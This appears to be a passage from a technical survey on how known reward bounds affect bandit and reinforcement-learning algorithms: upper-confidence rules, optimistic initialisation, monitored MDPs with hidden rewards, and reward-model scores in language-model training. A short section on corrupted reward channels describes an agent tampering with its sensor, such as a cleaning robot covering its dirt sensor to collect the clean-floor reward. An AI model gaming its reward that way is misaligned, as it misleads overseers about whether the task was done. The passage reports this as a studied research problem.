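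The multi-armed bandit isolates this loss. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward around a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. Regret is the reward the learner loses, on average, compared with choosing the best arm every time. A bandit is in effect an MDP with a single state, so the learner never has to pass through other states to reach an arm or wait for its reward.

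### How an upper-confidence rule uses the range

An upper-confidence rule, or UCB, picks the option with the highest score in each round. A common version of the score is

average payoff so far + (r_max − r_min) · √(2 ln T / N),

where N is the number of times the learner has already picked that option. The second term is a margin of error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An option can score highly because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

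Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. With the correct range of 1 and 100,000 rounds, the margin is 4.8/√N. The learner always picks the option with the higher score, which keeps the two scores roughly level, and it picks B about 1,700 times in total. Each pick of B loses 0.1 on average, so the regret is about 170, compared with 5,000 for choosing at random.

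If the designer assumes a range of 10, the margins are ten times wider and much larger than the difference between the options. The learner then picks B about 29,000 times and loses 2,900 in reward. In a long enough run, the regret is about 2(r_max − r_min)² ln T / Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two averages. Overstating the range by some factor therefore multiplies the regret by the square of that factor, as it did with labels.

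Too narrow a range can be worse. Suppose the designer assumes a range of 0.01. In one run out of five, the first try of A gives a reward of 0 and the first try of B gives 1. A's score is then 0.048, and B's average, which settles near 0.5, will almost certainly never fall that low. The learner never tries A again, so it cannot discover the mistake, and it loses 10,000.

Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) found both failures in the simulations in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, which used ten options and 100,000 rounds. When the assumed range was far too wide, UCB did no better than random choice. When it was a hundred times too narrow, regret grew in proportion to T. A range ten times too narrow had the same effect when payoffs varied widely, but it reduced regret when they varied little, because the true range is then much larger than the noise and a margin based on it is wider than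 necessary.

For normally distributed payoffs, the rule uses an assumed standard deviation instead of a range. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that if the best option varies more than the designer assumed, expected regret can grow as T raised to a power close to 1. Even with the right standard deviation, algorithms tuned for the lowest average regret have roughly a 1/x chance of a regret above x. Doubling the ln T in the margin, which is equivalent to assuming a standard deviation 41% larger, reduces that chance to roughly 1/x². A designer who is unsure of the range therefore has good reason to overestimate it.

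### Learning with an unknown range

Some regret bounds describe a fixed problem as T grows, while others cover the worst problem for each T. With a known range, UCB's regret on a fixed problem is of order ln T. In the worst case, it is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. When the gap between the arms' mean rewards is tiny, each mistake loses little reward, and when it is large, mistakes are easy to detect. The worst gap therefore lies in between, and it shrinks as T grows.

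Hadiji and Stoltz show that a learner can keep the worst-case rate without knowing the range. Their strategy, AHB, chooses options at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each option's estimated total payoff. It sets its own learning rate from the data and mixes in some uniformly random choices. Its choices stay the same if someone multiplies every payoff by 1,000 or adds a constant to all of them. For payoffs between m and M, its regret is at most

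7(M − m)√(TK ln K) + 10(M − m)K ln K.

The range appears in this bound only because larger payoffs make larger losses possible. For two options, 100,000 rounds and a reward range of 1, the bound is about 2,620.

Guaranteeing low worst-case regret without knowing the range makes regret grow faster on fixed problems. If a strategy guarantees a worst-case regret of (M − m)Φ(T) for every range, and Φ(T) grows more slowly than T, then its regret on any fixed problem is eventually at least about T/Φ(T) multiplied by one-sixteenth of the sum of the gaps. When Φ(T) is of order √T, so is this lower bound. Going from 100,000 rounds to a billion multiplies √T by 100 but ln T by only 1.8. AHB has a setting α, between ½ and 1, that controls the trade-off between the two rates. Its worst-case regret is of order T^α, and its regret on a fixed problem is of order T^(1−α).

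The proof works by adding a rare jackpot to option B, which pays 0.5 on average. With probability ε, the altered option instead pays 0.5 + 0.2/ε. This raises its average to 0.7, which makes it the best option. If ε = 0.001, the jackpot is 200.5, and a learner needs about 1,000 tries to see it once, until which point the altered option looks just like B.

The worst-case guarantee must also hold for the altered problem, where the range is roughly 0.2/ε, so the learner can lose at most about (0.2/ε)Φ(T) there. A learner that ignored the altered option would lose at least 0.1 per round, or 0.1T in all. If the bound is below 0.1T, the learner must try the option often enough to find the jackpot, which takes about 1/ε tries. It can't tell the two versions apart until it finds the jackpot, so it must try the ordinary B just as often and lose reward each time. This argument works for ε as small as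 about 2Φ(T)/T, so the number of wasted tries is of order T/Φ(T).

Only the upper end of the range, M, matters in this argument. Hadiji and Stoltz confirm that knowing M restores the ln T rate, while knowing the lower end, m, does not, although a known minimum is useful for other purposes, such as filling in rewards that never appear in the data. This makes sense because a rare, very high reward in a neglected option can stay hidden for a very long time. A rare, very low reward in a neglected option would only confirm that the learner was right to neglect it, and one in the favourite option will show up because the learner keeps choosing that option.

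A learner that gives up the √T guarantee can do better on fixed problems. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that when the range is unknown, no reasonable strategy can achieve regret that grows only as fast as ln T, but any slightly faster rate is achievable. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, achieve such rates for all light-tailed payoffs, including unbounded ones such as normal payoffs. Their method tries every option at least g(t) times by round t, where g grows slightly faster than ln t. If g(t) = (ln t)²/K, where K is the number of options, a learner with two options tries each at least 66 times in 100,000 rounds. Total regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the problem and may be large. By the trade-off above, a strategy with regret this low on fixed problems must have a worst-case regret that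 grows almost in proportion to T.

The forced tries are essential. Gupta and Sethi's team first considered a UCB rule that estimates the margin from the observed payoffs alone. Suppose one option always pays 1, and another pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The first try of the better option pays 0 nine times out of ten. Because the only observed payoff is then 0, the estimated margin is also 0, so the rule gives this option a score of 0 and never tries it again.

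An unknown range may matter less in practice than these rates suggest. In every setting Hadiji and Stoltz simulated, AHB did better than UCB with the correct range. The logarithmic rate also applies only late in learning. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove that regret grows almost linearly at first and note that many applications may end before the logarithmic phase begins.

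### Knowing the best average payoff

Even with a known range, UCB has to keep trying options it has rarely tried, because one of them might be better than the one that currently looks best. A learner given the best average payoff can stop exploring once it has found an option that reaches that payoff.

*Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) studies a learner that is given both the best average reward and the gap to the second best. In the example, it is told that one option has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. It sets a threshold halfway between them, at 0.55. If the higher observed average is above the threshold, the learner picks that option. Otherwise it tries both once more.

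After trying B once, the learner picks it again only if B's observed average is above 0.55 or both averages are below that threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that B's average is above 0.55 after s tries of B is at most exp(−0.005s), and these chances add up to less than 200 over all s. In the second case, A's average is too low, and the same calculation gives fewer than 200 such picks on average. The learner therefore picks B at most 401 times on average, and its average regret is at most 40.1, however many rounds it plays. For noisier payoffs, such as normal ones with variance 1, Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound of Δ + 16/Δ, or 160.1 here.

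Both facts have to be true. If the designer wrongly believes the best average is 0.8, the threshold moves to 0.75 and neither option stays above it, so the learner keeps alternating between them and loses 0.05 per round indefinitely. If the designer instead overstates the gap as 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.45, and an unlucky start with A can leave the learner stuck on B.

Understating the gap is safer than overstating it. Bubeck and colleagues give a second method that needs only a lower bound ε on the gap. When every option looks too poor, it picks one at random, favouring those whose averages are closest to the known best. For two options, its regret is at most Δ + (32/Δ) ln(5/ε). With a gap of Δ = 0.1, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this bound from about 1,250 to about 1,990. Using the smaller ε in the simple threshold rule could raise regret a hundredfold.

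If the learner knows the gap Δ between the options' average rewards but not the best average, regret again grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 and the other averages either 0.1 or −0.1. Trying the first option reveals nothing about the second, so the learner has to keep testing the second even when it looks worse. Bubeck and colleagues prove that regret is at least ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ) in one of the two cases.

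They also claimed that logarithmic growth was unavoidable when the learner knows the best average but not the gap. They later withdrew the proof, and the claim turned out to be false. Garivier and colleagues give a method that keeps as candidates all options whose observed averages are within a certain tolerance of the known best, and this tolerance shrinks as data accumulate. For two options, its regret never exceeds 36 ln(17/Δ)/Δ + 3Δ. With a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 1,850. UCB's regret, approximately 2 ln T/Δ, would take some 10⁴⁰ rounds to reach that level. The method's real regret may be far below the bound, but the guarantee by itself has little practical value.

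Thompson sampling can get the same facts from its prior. It draws a plausible average for each option from the learner's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Bubeck and Liu (2013) show in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that its regret also stays bounded when the prior includes the best average and a lower bound on the gap.

### A cap on value

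In an MDP, a known r_max limits the value of every state. An agent that earned the maximum at every step would collect

r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the cap is 100 times r_max. It follows from a fact about the task, unlike the ceilings that developers impose on reward-model scores.

Starting every estimate at the cap makes the agent explore. Suppose r_max is 1 and all Q-values start at 100. After each action, the learner moves that action's Q-value a tenth of the way towards the observed reward plus 0.99 times the highest Q-value in the next state. An action that gives no reward and leads to a new state drops from 100 to 99.9. The untried actions in the original state are still at 100, so the agent prefers them on its next visit. Actions that lead towards unexplored states also keep high values, which leads the agent to explore the whole environment.

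A loose bound slows this process down. In a state whose only action gives no reward and leads back to the same state, each update multiplies the Q-value by 0.999. If the designer sets r_max to 10 when 1 would do, the Q-value starts at 1,000 instead of 100 and needs about 2,300 updates to fall to 100.

Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, measured how much a loose bound hurts an existing algorithm, RandomizedQ. RandomizedQ handles tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so an agent at step h can earn at most H − h + 1 more. It starts its estimates at twice that amount because its designers needed the extra margin to prove a regret bound. It also resets some estimates to the starting value from time to time, so the loose bound hurts it repeatedly.

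Miskala-Dinç and Prins halved the starting value and changed nothing else. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is optimal play, the score rose from 9.5 to 47.4 in a task that requires a sequence of correct actions, and from 21.8 to 47.0 in a chain of 20 states. The 47.4 is less precise, with a margin of about 17 points, but both gains are large for halving one value.

An agent's model of the environment can also be optimistic. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) describes an earlier algorithm, R-max, which assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Once R-max has enough data on an action, it replaces that assumption with its estimates, so its optimism about the action disappears all at once. Szita and Lőrincz's own algorithm keeps the imaginary state but updates the model after every visit.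 In a task with six gambles of different odds and prizes, it collected a reward of 10.0 million in 5,000 steps, against 2.8 million for R-max.

They chose the imaginary state's reward by a rough search, settling on 2,000 in a task where the highest reward was 10,000. Using the true maximum guarantees optimism, but a lower value can work better when the agent is unlikely to earn the maximum at every step.

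If the starting values are too low, an agent can get stuck on a worse action, as in the bandit. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two actions with rewards of 0.1 and 1, whose estimates both start at 0. Once the agent tries either action, that action's estimate rises above 0, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries the other.

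Neural networks usually start with estimates near 0. Raising them at the start does not help for long, because training on states the agent has visited also changes the estimates for unvisited states in ways that are hard to predict. Rashid and colleagues instead add a separate bonus of C/(n + 1)^M to each Q-value, where n counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, setting C to the maximum return of 100 guarantees optimism for untried actions. With M = 2, the bonus falls to 25 after one try and to 1 after nine. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the counts with the errors of an ensemble of predictors, but the designer still has to choose the scale of the bonus.

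The cap can also keep very large bonuses from pushing an estimate out of bounds. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does this by shifting the estimate for a highly uncertain action towards R_max/(1 − γ).

### Optimism without a known scale

If the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards, the agent can estimate it from the first non-zero reward it sees. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, divide every reward by the size of that first one and then add γ − 1, which is −0.01 when γ = 0.99. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these penalties is −1. An initial estimate of 0 is then equivalent to expecting one reward of the first size on the next step. The penalty is potential-based shaping with a potential of 1 everywhere,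 so by Wiewiora's result it is equivalent to a change in the starting Q-values.

The method helped in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a road. In Private Eye, where the agent has to avoid penalties on a long route to a large reward, learning that a state was bad took much longer. The first reward can also be a poor guide to the scale of the rewards. If it is 1 and the goal is worth 100, a starting value of 1 is too low to be optimistic.

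Other algorithms need the range of a single reward but not the range of the total. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) assumes that average rewards lie in [0,1] and proves a regret bound whose main term is proportional to G/√H, where G is the largest total reward an agent can earn in an episode of H steps. In a task with 100 steps and a single reward of 1 at the goal, G is 1 instead of the 100 that the range allows, so this term is a hundred times smaller, even though the designer does not give the algorithm G. A second term does not shrink with G and can dominate in short runs.

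*Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also drops the assumption about single rewards. It presents the first algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for MDPs with unknown transitions and losses of unknown size, even when an adversary chooses the losses.

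## Using a known minimum when some rewards are never seen

High starting estimates make an agent explore, and the rewards it sees then correct those estimates. If some rewards stay hidden however often the agent acts, its estimates of them are never corrected. For example, if a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody tells it that it did something bad. The agent needs another rule for such rewards. One option is to assume they have the lowest possible value, r_min, which the designer then has to supply.

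### A second process that hides rewards

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses this household robot to introduce a model in which a second process, the monitor, controls whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and may have its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It also has its own reward, rᵐ, which often represents a penalty for monitoring.

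At each step, the agent sees the states of the environment and the monitor, and chooses an action for each. The environment generates a reward rᵉ. The monitor then gives the agent either a number or ⊥, which means the reward is unobserved. The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it doesn't see.

An agent can misjudge its options if it treats an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask to be monitored for free. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one leg and 2 on the other, while one between B and C earns −1 and 1. If the agent treats ⊥ as 0, it can ask for monitoring only on the leg that earns 2, so the trip between A and B appears to earn 2 when it actually earns −8.

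A better method is to keep an estimate of rᵉ for each environment state and action, update it only when a reward is visible, and use it at every step. This works because the monitor's state does not affect rᵉ, so the environment's part of the state is a representation that determines the reward, as position was in the earlier example where lighting was irrelevant. A robot that has seen the penalty for spilling water can still account for it when the owner is away.

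The model covers cases where the agent incurs a fixed penalty to see a reward, and cases where the monitor fails to respond to some requests or works only in certain rooms. Some rewards may never be visible, and the agent cannot estimate those by exploring.

### Problems the agent cannot tell apart

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice of three doors. The right door leads to a snake and the upper one to gold bars. The left door leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see the result of going left, so it can't learn which.

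Two monitored MDPs are indistinguishable if every history the agent could observe has the same probability in both. They share the same states, actions, transitions and monitor, and can differ only in the averages of rewards the agent never sees. [M] is the set of problems indistinguishable from the true problem M. When every reward is observable, [M] contains only M, and the agent can eventually learn an optimal policy. Otherwise, each hidden average could be anything from r_min to r_max.

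The minimax-optimal policy is the one with the highest guaranteed value, meaning its value in whichever problem in [M] is worst for it. One problem, M↓, is the worst for every policy, so finding the minimax-optimal policy doesn't require a search through infinitely many problems. In M↓, every hidden reward equals r_min. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, so lowering a hidden reward can never raise the value of any policy. The minimax-optimal policy is therefore the optimal policy for M↓.

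Suppose a robot can reach a chest worth 1 by a five-step route or a nine-step route, and γ = 0.99. The short route crosses an unseen cell on its third step, and all other steps earn nothing. In the worst case, the short route is worth

0.99⁴ + 0.99² · r_min = 0.9606 + 0.9801 · r_min,

while the long route is worth 0.99⁸ = 0.9227. The short route is better only if r_min is above about −0.039. If the designer states a minimum of −0.03, the robot crosses the unseen cell, and if the designer states −0.05, it takes the long way round. The robot's experience is the same in both cases, so the designer's number alone decides what it does.

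### How the algorithm combines optimism and pessimism

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why algorithms usually raise uncertain estimates when an agent can gather more data and lower them when it must learn from a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, raising uncertain estimates would only make the agent favour actions that the data barely covers.

An agent in a monitored MDP can gather data about some rewards but not others, and it doesn't know in advance which. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, has to learn which ones as it runs. It extends the earlier MBIE-EB, which estimates rewards and transitions from experience, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and plans as if the result were true.

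The extension starts by giving each unknown quantity its own bonus. For a joint state s and action a, the optimistic reward is

r̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ,aᵉ) + r̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ,aᵐ) + β/√N(s,a).

Here r̄ᵉ and r̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards seen so far, and the β values set the size of the bonuses. N(sᵐ,aᵐ) counts how often the agent took the monitor action in that monitor state, and N(s,a) does the same for the joint action and joint state. N(sᵉ,aᵉ) counts only the times the agent saw the environment reward. If that reward is never observable, this count stays at zero, so the agent remains optimistic about the reward and keeps returning to try to observe it.

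The algorithm therefore replaces the first two terms with r_min whenever N(sᵉ,aᵉ) is zero. The agent remains optimistic about transitions and monitor rewards but assumes that any environment reward it has not yet seen is as low as possible. Once it sees the reward, the algorithm uses the estimate and its bonus instead of r_min.

This creates the opposite problem, because the agent may avoid a good cell whose reward it could have seen with more effort. The algorithm solves this by running two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent follows the best policy under the rewards just described. In an "observe" episode, it ignores those rewards and tries to see environment rewards it has never seen.

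Observe episodes need a measure of how likely another attempt is to succeed. After n attempts without seeing the reward, the algorithm uses an upper confidence bound on the chance of seeing it, which in this case simplifies to

1 − exp(−b/n),

where b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, the bound is 26% after ten failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. If the true chance were as high as the bound, a run of failures that long would have a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. The agent earns this amount for trying an action whose environment reward it has not seen, plus a bonus for uncertain transitions. Once it sees the reward, the first term disappears and its attention moves elsewhere.

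Separate episodes for observing are useful because optimism about rewards does not necessarily lead an agent to use the monitor. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a room with a large coin and a small one, whose values the agent can see only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and takes the small one because it is closer. It never sees what the coin was worth, so it never corrects the estimate. To learn which coin is better, it has to press the button, which takes time and has no other benefit.

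The number of observe episodes grows as the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With the base of 1.005 that Kazemipour and colleagues list, nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes are observe episodes, but only about 1,850 of the first 10,000 are. The agent thus spends a shrinking share of its time trying to observe rewards that may be impossible to see.

### What a small chance of seeing a reward costs

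Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The symbol ρ stands for the smallest non-zero chance of seeing an environment reward. Rewards that are never observable don't count towards ρ, so they don't make the bound infinite.

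A rarely visible reward is hard to tell from one that is never visible. If an action's reward is visible 5% of the time, the agent needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the reward is visible 0.1% of the time, the agent needs 2,995. It must then see the reward often enough to estimate its average. Collecting the 185 labels per state mentioned earlier takes about 3,700 attempts when only one in 20 produces a label.

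Kazemipour and colleagues show that when each payoff of a bandit is visible with probability ρ, the number of tries any reliable learner needs must grow in proportion to 1/ρ.

The formula above applies when 1/ρ is larger than the number of states. When rewards are easier to see, the proof shows that learning the transitions takes longest, and |S| replaces 1/ρ. A grid of 100 cells with a monitor that can be on or off has 200 joint states, so the bound doesn't depend on ρ until ρ falls below roughly 0.5%. With five actions, episodes of 50 steps, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10²⁰ steps. The result shows how the difficulty grows but doesn't predict how long training will take, and Kazemipour and colleagues set the bonuses by hand in their experiments.

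### Tests with visible and hidden rewards

The experiments compare Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed-E², the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* and the best previous method for monitored MDPs. Directed-E² regularly seeks out the state-action pair it has tried least.

In River Swim, an agent can swim left with the current to a small reward or right against it to a reward of 1. Every reward is visible, so the task tests only exploration. Monitored MBIE-EB did much better than Directed-E².

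Bottleneck, a small grid, tests the use of r_min. The rewards are 1 for a chest, 0.1 for gold bars and −10 for a snake, and some cells have rewards that are never observable. A button turns the monitor on and off, and the agent receives −0.2 for each step with the monitor on. Under the worst-case assumption, the best policy is to avoid the snake and the cells with unobservable rewards, take the shortest remaining path to the chest, and turn the monitor off if it was on at the start. The agent turns it off because the designer penalized monitoring. The framework also allows a positive monitor reward, which would encourage the agent to leave the monitor on.

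Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy both when the active monitor showed every observable reward and when it showed each one only 5% of the time, though much more slowly in the second case. Directed-E² kept visiting the unseen cells because it started with random estimates of their rewards and never observed a reward that could correct them. Its recommended starting values lie between −0.1 and 0.1. In the two-route example, a random value from that range would send the robot through the unseen cell about 69% of the time.

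Kazemipour and colleagues point out that Directed-E² also converges to the minimax-optimal policy if its estimates start at the minimum. The known minimum therefore helps more than one algorithm, and the failure in Bottleneck was partly due to initialization. Even with a pessimistic start, however, Directed-E² performed worse when the monitor had many states and actions. In one such case, one of four experts was available at random, and the agent could see a reward only by asking that expert.

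Removing pessimism or observe episodes from Monitored MBIE-EB shows what each contributes. Without pessimism, the agent returned indefinitely to the cells whose rewards it never saw. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it still succeeded when the active monitor always showed observable rewards, because one visit was enough to tell whether a reward was observable. When the monitor showed them only 5% of the time, the agent gave up too early on rewards it could have seen.

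Monitored MBIE-EB also beat Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmarks from *Beyond Optimism* and performed about as well on the other five. These benchmarks contain no permanently hidden rewards, so the wins are evidence of better exploration but little evidence about the value of knowing r_min. Bottleneck is a more relevant test, but its hidden cells had a reward of −10, so the worst-case assumption was correct. The experiment therefore could not show how much pessimism hurts performance when the hidden cells are harmless.

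A designer may also know how the monitor works. When Kazemipour and colleagues gave the algorithm a model of the 5% monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy. It no longer had to discover which rewards were observable and how to reveal them.

### When the stated minimum is wrong

A minimum that is too high makes the agent take too many risks. Suppose the designer in the two-route example says that rewards are never below 0, but the unseen cell is worth −10. The robot takes the short route, whose true value is −8.84, 9.76 less than that of the long route. It repeats the mistake on every run because it never sees the penalty.

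A minimum that is too low makes the agent too cautious. If the designer states −10 and the unseen cell is harmless, the robot takes the long route and loses only 0.038 per run. In this case, setting the minimum too high loses more than 250 times as much. Lowering the minimum further has no effect, since the robot already avoids the cell.

Caution loses more reward when there is no safe route. If the only way to the chest is the five-step route, the robot should go only if r_min is above −0.98. With a stated minimum of −1, it stays at home and misses the whole 0.96 it would have earned if the route were harmless.

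Chance can have the same effect even when a safe route exists. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into an unseen cell on the third step of the nine-step route, and the slip does not delay it. A stated minimum of −10 lowers the route's value by only 0.1, but a minimum below about −94 makes the value negative, so the robot stays at home. A designer who cautiously picks −1,000 may therefore get a robot that does nothing.

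Kazemipour and colleagues apply r_min to the average reward of each state and action, which can be much higher than the lowest single reward. If the worst possible cell gives −10 once in a hundred visits and 0 otherwise, its average reward is −0.1. Setting r_min to −10 is still safe but may be far too cautious.

A correct minimum may not help to choose between options if it applies equally to all of them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example with two candidate responses to an input that did not appear in the training data. Some reward functions that fit the data reward only the first response, and others reward only the second. The lowest possible reward is therefore 0 for both, and assuming the worst does not help to choose between them. Likewise, if an agent can never see any environment reward, assuming the worst makes all actions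 equally bad apart from their monitoring costs.

A designer with more information can use a prior instead of assuming the worst case. If the unseen cell is worth either −10 or 0, the short route has the higher expected value when the chance of −10 is below about one in 260. A minimax agent ignores that chance, so it avoids the cell even if the designer is almost certain it is safe.

### Predicting unseen rewards from visible ones

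The minimax rule treats each unseen reward as unrelated to every visible one. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) instead train a neural network to predict rewards from features of the state. Their agent, a robot that waters plants on a 10 by 10 grid, earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for watering the floor. The network learns only from visible rewards, and the agent then trains on the network's predictions everywhere.

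In one experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water plants properly in both halves. The network's predictions were almost as accurate in the unmonitored half, where its average squared error was 1.004 times its error in the monitored half. A minimax agent would have assumed a reward of −1 for everything it did on the right, including watering a dry plant, so it would have left that half as quickly as possible.

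This does not contradict the earlier result that no agent can be sure of the optimal policy when rewards are hidden. That result allows each state's reward to be anything within the bounds. Using the network amounts to assuming that states with similar features have similar rewards, which rules out most of the problems the agent could not otherwise tell apart. This assumption is prior knowledge about the state representation, and it can be wrong.

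Mohammedalamen and Bowling show how wrong predictions of unseen rewards can be by adding cacti, which should not be watered, to the unmonitored half only. The features distinguished cacti ([0,1,1]) from other plants ([1,1,0]), but the robot had never seen the penalty of −1 for watering a cactus, and it watered both at similar rates. The squared error on unseen rewards was more than two billion times the error on visible ones, mainly because the network fitted the visible rewards almost exactly. That near-perfect fit didn't reveal the mistake, and the ratio doesn't measure how much harm the mistake did.

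They then tested a more cautious method. The monitored half now contained both ordinary plants and cacti, while the other half also contained plants with new codes. They trained 500 networks from different random starting points instead of just one. At each training step, the "1-of-10" method draws ten networks and improves the policy according to the one that gives it the lowest value. The "5-of-10" method uses the average of the worst five.

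A linear reward shows why the networks might predict different rewards for a new plant. Suppose the reward for watering a plant is a weighted sum of the three numbers in its code. The first two weights must add up to 1 to fit ordinary plants, and the last two must add up to −1 to fit cacti. The weights (1, 0, −1) satisfy both conditions and give the new plant, [1,0,0], a reward of 1. The weights (−1, 2, −3) fit just as well but give it −1. A method that acts on the lower prediction will leave the plant alone.

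The single network watered plants with the code [1,0,0] about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest the network treated them as "super-plants" because their code is the exact opposite of a cactus's.

| Plant | Waterings per episode, single network | 5-of-10, relative to single network | 1-of-10, relative to single network |
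|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| New, code [1,0,0] | 4.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| New, code [1,1,1] | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| New, code [0,1,0] | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The cautious policies watered the new plants much less and the ordinary ones slightly more. Some of the improvement may come from having many networks, since a well-trained group is often more accurate than a single network. The figure for [1,0,0] is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02 for the single network.

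The cautious method doesn't need a known minimum, but it protects the agent only where the networks disagree. If every network wrongly predicts that watering a cactus earns 1, the worst prediction is still 1. An agent following the minimax rule would avoid watering the cactus whatever the networks predicted, but it would also avoid watering every ordinary plant whose reward is hidden.

### When visible rewards are false

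All these results assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it either shows the real environment reward or returns ⊥. Parisi and colleagues allow for other monitors in their general framework and show how one could mislead an agent. Many reinforcement learning systems clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. In the example of the three places, clipping changes the rewards between A and B from −10 and 2 to −1 and 1, so a trip with a total reward of −8 looks the same as one with a total of 0. Knowing that r_min is −10 would not help distinguish the two trips, because the −1 in either could be a clipped −10.

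Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study the general problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The agent sees a number in every state, but in some states the number is wrong, perhaps because a sensor is faulty or the agent has interfered with it. A cleaning robot might cover its dirt sensor and receive the reward for a clean floor. Under a truthful monitor, covering the sensor could only produce ⊥, and the robot would gain no environment reward.

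When a reward is hidden, the agent sees ⊥ and can fall back on r_min. A corrupted reward has no such marker, and known bounds reveal it only if the displayed value falls outside them. Suppose the cell on the short route is worth −10 but displays 0. Monitored MBIE-EB would record the 0, stop using r_min for that cell and treat the 0 as more certain with every visit. The robot would lose 9.76 on each run, the same as with a false minimum, even though the designer's minimum was correct.

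Everitt and colleagues prove that if the designer can't rule out any true reward or any form of corruption, no agent can do well in all cases. The worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. More data from the same source doesn't help, because any displayed rewards are compatible with any true rewards.

An agent can do better if it can learn about the reward of one state while in another, because a fault in one state then can't corrupt all the evidence about that state. For example, if three different states each report on the same cell, and the designer knows that at most one of the three is corrupted, the majority is always right. The designer then needs to know how much of the evidence could be false, which is a different kind of fact from the lowest possible reward.

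## Putting a ceiling on reward-model scores in language-model training

In the earlier cases, r_min and r_max were facts about a task. Developers who train a language model on human preferences rarely know such bounds, because the scores they use as rewards have no natural limits. Some impose a limit anyway. Unlike a known bound, an imposed one carries no information about what people want. It changes the training reward, and the change may or may not lead to better answers.

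In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe writing an answer as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The transition appends that token to the state, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. If no program can check the answer, the reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons. With β = 1, the earlier formula for comparisons gives the probability that answer y is preferred to answer y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function.

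Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). They also have no upper limit, because if people always choose one answer over another, the fit improves every time training widens the gap between their scores. Reward models also differ greatly in scale. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic, a correct answer, −1.3, and another gave him 0.084. The first model also gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

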